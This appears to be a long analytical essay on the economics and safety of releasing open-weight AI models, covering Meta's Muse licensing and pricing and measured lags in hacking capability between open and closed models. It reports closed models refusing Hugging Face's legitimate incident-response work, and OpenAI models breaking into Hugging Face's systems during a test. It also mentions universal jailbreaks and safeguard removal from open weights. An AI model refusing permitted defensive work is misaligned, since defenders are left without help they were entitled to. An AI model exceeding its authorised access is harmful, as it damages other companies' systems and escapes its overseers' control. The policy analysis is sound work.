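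A shortage of chips may further reduce the sales a developer loses by publishing its weights. After K3's launch, demand strained Moonshot's graphics processors so badly that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. A company that can't serve all its customers loses little when some of them run the model elsewhere. Alibaba designs its own chips and plans to build 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, so it can expect to serve many more of the people who want its best model. It would therefore lose more sales by publishing the weights. If that difference explains their decisions, Moonshot may become more closed as it gets more chips, even if its rank stays the same.

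## Whether open release near the frontier can be paid for

Meta has far more computing capacity than Moonshot, so it could serve more paying customers and would lose more sales by publishing a leading model. This hardly mattered in the Llama years, because selling access to models was not Meta's business. Selling access became part of its business in 2026, which allows a test of the revenue explanation, that Meta opens models as long as it does not earn money by selling access to them.

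### When Meta began to sell access

Meta closed its flagship model three months before it began selling access to the public. When Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026, people could use it on Meta's website and in its app, but only selected users got a private API preview, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. In May, Meta was planning to test two paid plans for its assistant, at $7.99 and $19.99 a month, according to ChatAI's *Meta Expands Subscription Push With New AI and Social Media Premium Plans*. The API opened to American developers on 8 July.

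The table lists Meta's releases alongside what Meta was selling at the time. API prices are per million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads (input) and writes (output).

| Date in 2026 | Release | What Meta was selling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark, closed | No public API access |
| 8 July | Muse Spark 1.1, closed | API access at $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2, closed | API access |
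| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, open | API access to Muse Spark, but not to Glimmer |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder, closed | API access at $4 for input and $20 for output, and subscriptions |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder Full, closed | Subscriptions only |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, open | API access to Wonder and Muse Spark 1.3, and subscriptions |

Meta launched Muse Code, its programming tool, in August and had three paid plans for it less than a month later, at $5, $15 and $50 a month. The $5 plan allows 10 to 50 requests every five hours and the $50 plan allows ten times as many, according to Subscription Insider's *Meta Adds Monthly Plans as Muse Code Exits Beta*. The Muse personal assistant followed on 8 September, with a free tier and plans at $20 and $100. Wang told Axios that most people would need only the free tier, and that heavy users' subscriptions would help cover computing costs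 (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Wonder Full is available only through Muse Code, apparently on the $50 plan and a newer $200 plan, according to The Free Press Journal.

Muse Spark contradicts the revenue explanation if that explanation is about current sales, because Meta withheld the weights when the public could not yet buy access. Expected sales fit the decision much better, since Meta was already showing the API to selected users on launch day and Bloomberg had reported four months earlier that Meta might sell access to the model. But the order of events would also fit if Meta had decided to withhold the weights for other reasons and planned sales afterward.

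Meta's prices are better evidence of how much more a leading model can earn. In July Zuckerberg said that other labs' pricing was "very extreme" and had "very high margins", according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Three months later Meta priced Wonder the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A job that uses a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would have cost $2.10 on Muse Spark 1.1 and costs $8 on Wonder. Some of the difference may cover higher running costs. Meta could hardly keep that price if it published the weights, because hosting companies could then offer the same model for little more than it costs to run.

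Muse has brought in little money so far. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, including $63.06 billion from advertising and $1.1 billion in "other revenue", according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026), a repost of market commentary. Other revenue grew by 59 percent in a year, or roughly $0.4 billion. Unless older products in that category shrank, this is about the most that Muse can have earned, and it also includes the new premium subscriptions to Facebook and WhatsApp. The quarter ended three weeks after the assistant went on sale and before Wonder did. Still, a company of this size would not reverse a release policy for $0.4 billion a quarter, so the revenue explanation has to rest on what Meta hopes to earn later. ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reported that Susan Li, the chief financial officer,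 said investment in the superintelligence group was laying the ground for significant new revenue.

Meta loses data as well as money when people run a model on their own machines. It offers developers a steep discount on the API if they let it train on their prompts and the model's answers. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, points out that downloaded weights send none of this data back. He argues that, for a company that wants to build a personal assistant, records of how people use AI agents are the valuable thing to give up. The earlier inequality omits this loss, which would give Meta a reason to keep a good model closed even if it charged nobody.

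### What the capital spending pays for

Meta reported capital spending of about $39 billion for 2024, the year Zuckerberg wrote his letter in favour of openness. It spent $72.2 billion in 2025, and in October 2026 it expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion that year. The middle of that range would be about three and a half times the 2024 figure. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's operations generated $32.79 billion in cash and its capital spending was $34.91 billion, so its free cash flow was negative.

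The money spent making a model is gone once the model exists, as Patience says, so the company should then compare only what it would gain by publishing the model with what it would gain by selling access. A higher development cost alone shouldn't make the company less willing to give the model away, though it seems obvious that it would.

Higher training costs need not change what a company does with a finished model, but they can stop it from building one that it means to give away. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model costs 5 to train, that publishing it would bring the company 4 through better products and outside improvements, and that selling access instead would bring 3. Once the model is trained, the company should publish it, although it will lose 1 on the whole project. A company that foresaw this would not train the model. If training cost only 1, the company would train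 the model, publish it and come out 3 ahead.

The spending also affects the decision indirectly, by raising the revenue that Meta would lose by publishing. It pays for a better model, which customers will pay more for, and for data centres in which Meta can serve those customers itself. If Jamison and Yu's estimates are right, most of the benefits of openness arrive later than the costs, so negative free cash flow adds some urgency. But Meta has $82.45 billion in cash and securities, so it is not being forced to sell access to its models.

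Only part of this spending goes toward any one model, and most of it would probably have happened even if Meta had never published any weights. Capital spending covers buildings and chips that Meta uses for years to choose posts and advertisements, run its assistant and train successive models. Li says the AI investments already add substantial advertising revenue by holding users' attention and improving recommendations. Dividing $140 billion by the number of models Meta released in 2026 therefore would not give the cost of openness.

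Meta also has to pay to run its models for users. Li warned in October that Muse needs so much computing that adding users will require "significant investment", though she expected Meta to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Releasing a model openly does little to reduce this cost. Meta saves on chips and electricity when customers run the model on their own hardware, but the hundreds of millions of people who use its assistant are not going to install an 816-billion-parameter model.

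### Who must pay under the Muse licences

Meta's two open-weight models have very different terms. Muse Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the model without paying Meta. Patience calls it the most permissive licence Meta has put on a large general model. It has none of the special terms in Meta's Llama licences, which limited the number of users, banned certain uses and set conditions on passing the model to others. In *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026), Amanda Brock, the head of the advocacy group OpenUK, agrees that Glimmer has no commercial restrictions.

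Muse Spark Open is covered by the Muse Model License. According to Financial Express, a business must notify Meta and sign a separate commercial agreement if it and its affiliates had more than $20 million in gross revenue over the previous twelve months and it wants to offer the model, or outputs derived from it, to others through an API or similar hosted service.

A large bank that runs Muse Spark Open on its own servers for its own staff would therefore not need an agreement, however high its revenue. A start-up with $5 million in revenue that sells access wouldn't need one either, but a cloud company that rents the model out by the token would. It is less clear whether a large software firm that builds the model into its own product would need one, because that could depend on whether the product counts as a hosted model service. The reported terms don't set a fee, so companies that need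 an agreement would presumably negotiate the price.

The size limit is much lower than in the Llama licences, but it applies only to reselling access, a business Meta entered in July. This is the clearest sign that access revenue mattered to Meta in October. Meta had judged the model safe to publish, and the model was 19 points behind the leader, so neither danger nor a wish to protect a lead explains the clause. But the clause does not prove that revenue decides what Meta opens, because Zuckerberg already wanted a share of cloud companies' resale income in 2024 and still published his best model then.

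Other developers set similar terms, and at least one has become stricter as its models improved. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, its licence required only attribution from larger commercial users, as Willison (2026) recalls. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot requires large companies that resell the model to sign an agreement with it. DeepSeek's licence still sets no revenue limit, so a cloud company can sell access to DeepSeek's models without paying DeepSeek.

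### Ways to pay for an open model

A developer can charge the companies that host its model and let everyone else use it free. This can work for a model at the frontier, because more customers want a better model and hosts will pay more to carry it. Google's and Amazon's cloud services offer Muse Spark Open, according to TechCentral.ie, as does Nebius, a Dutch company in which Meta has invested heavily. But the developer collects only a share of what hosts earn, and nothing from companies that run the model themselves. The heaviest users have the most reason to do that, and they would have been the best customers for a closed model. Meta may also find it hard to collect from hosts in China, where Wang expects developers to use Muse Spark Open.

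The same arrangement suits a company that is short of chips. An expert told Scientific American that publishing weights lets Chinese developers use computing capacity that other companies have already built. If hosts pay a licence fee, the developer earns money from customers it could not have served itself. Meta is in the opposite position because it has enormous data centres of its own to fill.

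Advertising can also pay for open models. Meta and Google can subsidise the whole cost of AI from it, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on selling access. But Google keeps Gemini closed, so being able to pay for open release is not in itself a reason to publish. Advertising supports openness at the frontier only if the company makes its money from AI through advertising and would earn little from selling access. That described Meta in 2024, but by October 2026 it was selling Wonder at the same price as one of Anthropic's best models.

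Meta's new assistant, which launched without advertising, may move the company further from that position. Zuckerberg's August essay proposed free service for billions of people and an auction for extra computing power, a way of charging that, according to Patience, no other AI company has proposed. If the auction raises much money, Meta will have one more reason to keep its best model for itself.

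Hardware sales give companies such as Nvidia a steadier reason to fund open models, because a laptop that can run a capable assistant is easier to sell. Meta named AMD, Arm, Dell, Intel and Nvidia as partners in making Muse Glimmer run well. But these companies benefit from the model without paying to train it, and each would prefer that another company paid. Nvidia could afford to pay for such a model alone, but whether it would publish a leading one is untested.

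Opening the previous generation is cheaper. Meta had already recovered what it could from Muse Spark 1.2 as its flagship, and by October customers who wanted its best model had to buy Wonder. The open release mostly cost Meta the extra safety training and some lost sales of the older model. Meta can keep doing this as long as it keeps producing new generations, and the open model may be only a few months old. But this approach can't fund an open model at the frontier, because it relies on Meta earning money from a newer closed model.

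The same is true of distillation, which let Meta make Glimmer for much less than it would cost to develop a model of that quality from scratch. A small distilled model can be excellent for its size, but somebody has to pay for the larger model first. Patience thinks Meta gave up almost no revenue by publishing Glimmer, because Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's models were already competing for the same customers. But Glimmer's licence lets rivals use it to train or grade their own models, so some of the value of the closed model passes to them.

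Public money is the only source of funding that doesn't have to depend on sales or advertising. The standard economic argument for it is that an open model benefits many people who pay its developer nothing, so companies tend to supply too few. A government could train a model itself or pay a company to publish one that the company would otherwise sell. That payment would have to cover the lost sales, which are greatest when the model leads, and the government would have to pay again when a better model replaced it. The companies whose models led the Artificial Analysis index in 2026 were all private, so there is no publicly funded example at the frontier to judge by.

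The changes Zuckerberg wants to the rules on training data and distillation would make open models cheaper to build but would not replace the revenue from a closed one. The EU's AI Act already exempts open models from certain documentation duties. As TechCentral.ie explains, the exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, which is more likely for a model near the frontier. Models near the frontier are also the most expensive to release openly.

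Three of these sources could still pay for an open model at the frontier: licence fees from hosts, public money, and a main business that gains more from openness than the company could earn by selling access. No company has yet shown that any of the three is enough to pay for the world's best model if its weights are published. Nearly all of the sources work for a model a few months behind, though the cheapest rely on a profitable closed model.

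### Whether openness needs any one company

A defender of open weights can accept all this and reply that users need only one good open model, which doesn't have to come from Meta. Several companies can supply one, for different reasons. If Meta stops releasing open weights, a competitor that still wants to set the standard has fewer rivals and more to gain. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* argues similarly that countries now compete to supply the open model that developers everywhere build on by default.

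Events since 2025 give this reply some support. While Meta published nothing new, open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) took a large share of downloads on Hugging Face, and Meta then returned with an American alternative. Patience sees the return as a reaction, because Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 only five days after launching it as a closed model. He probably overstates how sudden it was, since Wang had already said in April that Meta planned to open future versions, as The Decoder reported. Competition may have had more effect on when and what Meta published than on whether it published at all.

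Competition also makes openness cheaper, as in Habibi's economic model, because a good free alternative limits what a company can charge for access, so the company gives up less revenue by publishing. But a company that moves well ahead of the open models can charge more, and its access revenue rises just when publication would be most valuable to everyone else. Competition among open developers can therefore sustain a supply of good open models without ever producing one that leads the field.

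The reply is weaker if the companies would all stop releasing weights for the same reason. Moonshot's shortage of chips, for instance, may be temporary and shared by other Chinese developers. If it ended, several of them could find at about the same time that selling access paid better than open release. Relying on five suppliers is much safer for a user than relying on Meta only if the five don't all depend on the same conditions.

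A government might pay for open models to gain influence or avoid dependence on foreign companies, even when no company would profit from releasing them. This support would be conditional too, since a government that funds open models to compete abroad could withdraw if it fell behind or came to fear what others did with the weights. But its reasons differ from those of the companies, so it is less likely to stop at the same time.

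### What users lose when a supplier stops

If Meta stopped publishing new models, a hospital that runs Llama 4 on its own machines could keep using it indefinitely, whereas a customer of a closed model loses access when the company shuts the model down. In this respect, an unreliable supplier of open weights is safer for customers than an equally unreliable supplier of API access.

The hospital does lose its route to better models. Suppose it has trained its copy on its own paperwork and spent months testing the results. If the next version of Llama had been open, much of the test material and experience would have carried over. Without an open successor, the hospital can keep a model that falls further behind each month, start again with another company's open weights, or send patient records to a closed service, which may be what it chose open weights to avoid. Many developers had built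 on Llama, and *Life After Llama* reports that the closed release of Muse Spark worried them.

Businesses also need someone to maintain the model. Apache 2.0 gives a company wide freedom to build Glimmer into a product, but it does not entitle the company to support, safety updates or compensation if the model causes damage. While Meta is still developing its open models, users can hope that the next version will fix a fault. Once Meta stops, they must find and repair faults themselves or pay someone else to do it.

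Switching between closed services is easier in some ways. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) says that developers can move to Meta's service by changing a couple of lines, because it accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A customer who has only written instructions for a model can switch this quickly, but one who has retrained the weights has to repeat that work on each new model. The freedom to modify a model therefore also makes its users more dependent on the next release.

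Patience argued that a business planning several years ahead would find it hard to predict a supplier that had changed its licensing twice in six months. He thought Meta's plan to involve its independent directors was meant to reassure such customers, and that the real test would come when Meta had a frontier model to release. Meta had one two months later and kept it closed. The plan could not have reassured those customers much anyway, because it did not let the directors require a release. A contract that obliged Meta to publish each model by a fixed date after its launch would be worth more to customers, but Meta could then no longer wait to learn what a model could earn before deciding whether to publish it.

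## Whether open release is safe only while it trails the frontier

Even if someone were willing to pay for an open model at the frontier, publishing it might not be safe. People have been downloading Llama and its successors since 2023, and supporters of open weights can point out that no catastrophe has followed. The sceptics' reply has four steps:

1. Past open releases did limited harm.
2. The released models trailed closed ones.
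3. The delay gave defenders time to prepare for each new capability.
4. So the good record does not show that release at the frontier would be safe.

This conclusion is modest. There is hardly any experience of releasing open models without a delay, so we lack the evidence to say whether a frontier release would end badly, even if the delay did little good. The claim that open release is safe *only* while it trails the frontier is much stronger, because it requires that the delay was what protected people and that trailing models are safe to release.

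### How much harm past releases did

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the research was too thin to establish how much danger open models had added. It did judge the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators make easy to produce. "Limited harm" is therefore a fair description of the record on catastrophes, but not of the record on these images.

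The record is also hard to interpret. A closed developer can search its logs for signs of an attack, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that people can run copies of an open model on private systems, where no one monitors them. Some harm may therefore have gone undetected.

Closed models have caused harm too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Some sceptics of the danger note that GPT-5.5, a closed model available to the public, matched Anthropic's tightly restricted Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Epoch AI reports that they also point to the lack of a cyber catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch. This is mildly reassuring about powerful models in general, but OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so its launch is weak evidence of what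 would happen if anyone could download such a model.

Earlier open models may have done little damage because they weren't capable enough to do more. If so, their record is weak evidence that future open models will be safe, even if those models trail the frontier by just as much. A model four months behind the frontier in 2027 could be much more dangerous than the best closed model of 2024.

Trailing models already seem to have become more capable in this way. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to attack from start to finish. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed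 models managed six or seven. The testers still concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it a way in and told it to attack. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would usually be harder.

### How far open models trail

The best-supported step in the argument is that open models have trailed closed ones. The length of the lag is less certain, since it varies with the subject and the method.

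Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day of that period, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. They recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5 percent of the time. When they replaced this generous test with one that required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

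Whether Kimi K2.6 had caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro depends on the test. K2.6 came out on 20 April and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, while Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older, scored 153.5. K2.6 had therefore not caught up on the strict test, but both scores are uncertain by several points, so the two can count as level on a generous test.

Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so the frontier may be further ahead than outsiders can measure.

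In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 looked close to GPT-5.5 on a public benchmark but was far behind on a private test. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On a private test that CAISI built, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0.

For the safety argument, the lag in dangerous skills matters more than the lag in general ability. In July 2026 the UK's AISI published its first public analysis of the lag in hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks were within reach of a technically minded beginner, and the hardest needed more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about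 as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier.

AISI also ran both models on the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it had fewer networks to test on and a model can get stuck for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as losing track of a long plan. Overall, it put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured privately for models released between January and September 2025.

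In a newer estimate from October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking skills, at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Other estimates range more widely. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability. A personal project based on the Artificial Analysis index put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind.

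| Measured by | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the strict test |
| Digital Watch, citing CAISI, April 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
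| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not establish a trend. The lag AISI measured in hacking shrank between 2025 and 2026, but the lag Epoch measured in general ability grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch's October estimate of the hacking lag is longer than AISI's July estimate for the short tasks, but the two organisations used different tests.

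A stable lag can also lengthen suddenly if the frontier jumps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat them. Three months later, the open model K3 still had not repeated them. CAISI and AISI gave K3 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and asked it to turn each one into a working attack. K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

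### Whether the lag protects anyone

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. How much it helps depends on how long they need to prepare for a new dangerous capability, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders need six months. A closed model reaches the new capability first, and an open model follows four months later. The defenders still have two months of work left when the open model appears, so they are exposed for two months. If the first model with the capability is an open one, they are exposed for all six:

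exposure = adaptation time − lag (or zero, if the lag is longer)

Now suppose that open access speeds up defence, because many more people can look for flaws and repair them, and cuts the adaptation time to three months. With no lag, the defenders are exposed for three months, which is half as long as before but still a month longer than with the trailing release. To do better than the trailing release in this example, openness would have to cut the adaptation time to less than two months, saving defenders more time than the lag gives them.

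Even this comparison slightly overstates the benefit of releasing at the frontier, because defenders also get the open model after a trailing release, just later. If open access doubles their speed, they finish the last two months of work in one. The table also includes this case and one in which defenders can't use the closed model and get nothing done during the lag.

| Release | Defenders during the lag | Effect of open access | Exposure |
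|---|---|---|---|
| Four months behind | Work with the closed model | None | 2 months |
| At the frontier | No lag | None | 6 months |
| At the frontier | No lag | Doubles their speed | 3 months |
| Four months behind | Work with the closed model | Doubles their speed | 1 month |
| Four months behind | Have no access and make no progress | Doubles their speed | 3 months |

In the last row, the lag postpones the danger without reducing it. So the argument depends both on whether openness speeds up defence and on who can use the closed model in the meantime. ORF Middle East, a research institute, says that American developers limit access to their best hacking models to a few hundred approved organisations, and that no one drawing up such a list can predict who will be attacked next. A four-month lag may give very little protection to a company that isn't on the list.

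A few hundred organisations can still protect many others if they make widely used software. When a browser maker repairs a flaw that an AI model found, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. A lag between frontier and open models makes this kind of work possible. The lag helps much less with a company's own mistakes, such as a badly configured server, because only that company can fix them.

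Some delays in defence have little to do with how good the defenders' AI is. In October, researchers at Epoch gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A published fix reveals the flaw it repairs, and the model turned these fixes into one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had already found and repaired the flaws, so they would have needed to deliver the updates faster or publish the fixes later, rather than use better AI to find flaws.

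The experiment is also evidence against the view that trailing models are safe. GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind the closed frontier models in hacking, but it was still good enough to beat the update.

Nobody has measured adaptation time as AISI and Epoch have measured the lag, but it must vary enormously. A browser can update itself within days of a fix. Some hospital equipment will never get one, so a lag of any length only delays the danger to that equipment. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, adds that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack is shrinking. If defenders need to repair flaws within days, they can't keep taking months,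 whatever the lag.

The claim that a delay gives defenders time to prepare is therefore plausible for widely used software whose makers have early access to closed models, but weak for everyone else. It also mostly concerns computer security, where fixes are possible and can spread quickly. Preparing for a biological weapon may mean developing and stockpiling a vaccine, and a few extra months might not be enough.

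### What one more release adds

The lag compares open models with closed ones, but a developer deciding whether to publish also needs to consider what people can already download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing models and other tools.

Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to first specify a threat, meaning who would attack whom and how. Researchers then estimate how serious that threat already is without open models, and how well existing defences deal with it. After that, they look for evidence that open models make it worse, and ask how easily society could defend itself against the increase. Kapoor and colleagues also ask researchers to state their assumptions, because many disagreements about open models come from studies that covered different steps.

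An open model can write fraudulent emails, but so can a person or a closed chatbot, and a spam filter can block the message whoever wrote it. The marginal risk is therefore small, even if the total harm from fraudulent emails is large. A model that could plan an attack on a power grid, when no available tool was nearly as capable, would have a high marginal risk even if few people ever attempted such an attack.

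By this measure, Muse Spark Open's rank among open models matters as much as its distance from the closed frontier. When Meta published it, people could already download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Nathan Lambert ranked above it. An attacker who wanted the most capable open model had little reason to switch, but an American company with a rule against Chinese models did. So the release may have helped defenders more than attackers. That judgement is provisional, because a middling model can still be unusually good at one dangerous task.

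Muse Wonder, by contrast, would probably have been the most capable open-weight model in the world if Meta had published it, and attackers would have had no equivalent to download. Meta therefore had a respectable safety reason for treating the two models differently, whether or not that was its actual reason. The comparison between the first Muse Spark, in April, and Kimi K2.6, which came out later that month, is too close to call. Epoch AI scored Muse Spark at 155.1 and K2.6 at 151.6, but Artificial Analysis had K2.6 slightly ahead.

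Releasing an open model that trails the best closed one may still add marginal risk, because a closed model is only a partial substitute. Its developer can refuse requests and block accounts, but anyone with an open model's weights can remove its safeguards. For an attacker who needs a model that won't refuse, the best open model may therefore be the most capable one available, even if it is six months behind the best closed one.

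Attackers using open models are better placed than some of the published lags suggest, because CAISI turned off the closed models' outer layer of safeguards to measure their full capabilities, whereas the public gets those models with the safeguards on. When CAISI tested refusals separately, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an attack when the task was not described as malicious. In tests by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that the most capable models are not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

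The same article reports, though, that Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These prompts get round a model's safeguards on almost any subject. The more easily people can trick closed models, the less an open one adds to the risk. But Google and xAI can repair their closed models once they learn of a jailbreak.

An open release can also make attacks cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as Opus, so these are not prices for the same result. But an attacker with a thousand possible victims can accept a lower success rate if each attempt costs about a dollar. Lower prices also let defenders test their own systems more often.

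Judging each release by the risk it adds overlooks how risk accumulates. If every new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its own release changed very little, but after ten releases the public has a model that nobody would have published in one step. Marginal risk is still the right way to estimate the effect of one decision. But governments can't use it to judge whether the total risk has become too high, nor can developers use it to judge whether their small step is the one that makes an attack possible for the first time.

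### The balance of power

Zuckerberg disagrees with the sceptics about the effect of the lag. In his August 2026 essay he argued for a balance of power in AI, and he told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any specific danger others were raising.

On this view, the months of lag that the sceptics count as protection are dangerous, because a closed developer and its approved customers can do things during that time that nobody else can do or defend against. The worked example leaves this out because it assumes that defenders get the new capability first. If an attacker is among the first to get it, or if the developer loses control of its own model, everyone else faces the threat without access to the same capability.

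In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Fortune (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work, which involved sending them large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

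Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. It says its approach let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model itself also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys in it, inside the company. This is good evidence that openness can speed up defence, since the defender had tried the closed alternative and found it didn't work. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded more broadly that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more.

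Hugging Face investigated the break-in with GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind the frontier on AISI's short hacking tasks. The model was good enough, so the case is not evidence that defenders need open models at the frontier. Investigating a break-in is also easier than preventing one. Few victims are as well prepared as Hugging Face, which employs AI specialists and already had the infrastructure to run a large model. A small hospital would not have known how to use the same weights.

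A closed developer could also have solved the problem by giving Hugging Face a version without the restrictions, though it would have had to check who was asking and approve the request during the attack. Programmes for granting this kind of access might improve, but a company that already has the weights doesn't need approval.

Papadatos thought Delangue had overstated the case. He said attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Attack might also be easier even if both sides have the same model, because an attacker needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to close all of them. An attacker also usually loses little when an attack fails and can try again, whereas a repair that goes wrong might shut down a hospital's computers.

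Defenders have advantages too. They can examine their own source code before anyone attacks, and one repair to a popular program protects all its users. Zuckerberg's argument works best for software, where these advantages apply, and much less well for biology, where the attacker chooses the pathogen and the defender has to protect human bodies, which can't be updated like software.

The other reply is that a developer can't take a release back. Suppose a developer is unsure whether attackers or defenders will gain more from its model. If it keeps the model closed for a few months and learns that defenders would have gained more, it can publish then, though people like Hugging Face's engineers will have gone without the model's help in the meantime. But if it publishes immediately and learns that attackers gained more, it can do nothing about the copies. This favours waiting when the possible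 harm is very large and the developer could learn something in a few months. The argument is weak if an equally good open model is already available, since waiting would then protect nobody.

Zuckerberg's worry about concentration is a reason to prevent a permanent monopoly on powerful AI, but open models that arrive four to seven months late already do a good deal to prevent one. To justify publishing at the frontier, he would need to show that a few months of exclusive control are more dangerous than giving everyone the capability before defenders have prepared. The attack on Hugging Face shows that a closed developer can do damage in that time, but not which danger is greater.

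### The American decision not to test open models

On 4 August 2026 the Trump administration told AI developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* attributes this to two people familiar with the discussions, which included staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The tests stem from an order Trump signed in June. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the order allows the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release, and the new rules apply to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

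The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the exemption also covers Chinese open models. The White House did not publish the rules, so all of this comes from anonymous sources. Xinhua, citing American media, reported that an open model might still face a review later if its abilities increased sharply.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open models and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for mandatory reviews of open and closed models alike. Five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They also worried that unpredictable restrictions on American models would make Chinese ones look more attractive.

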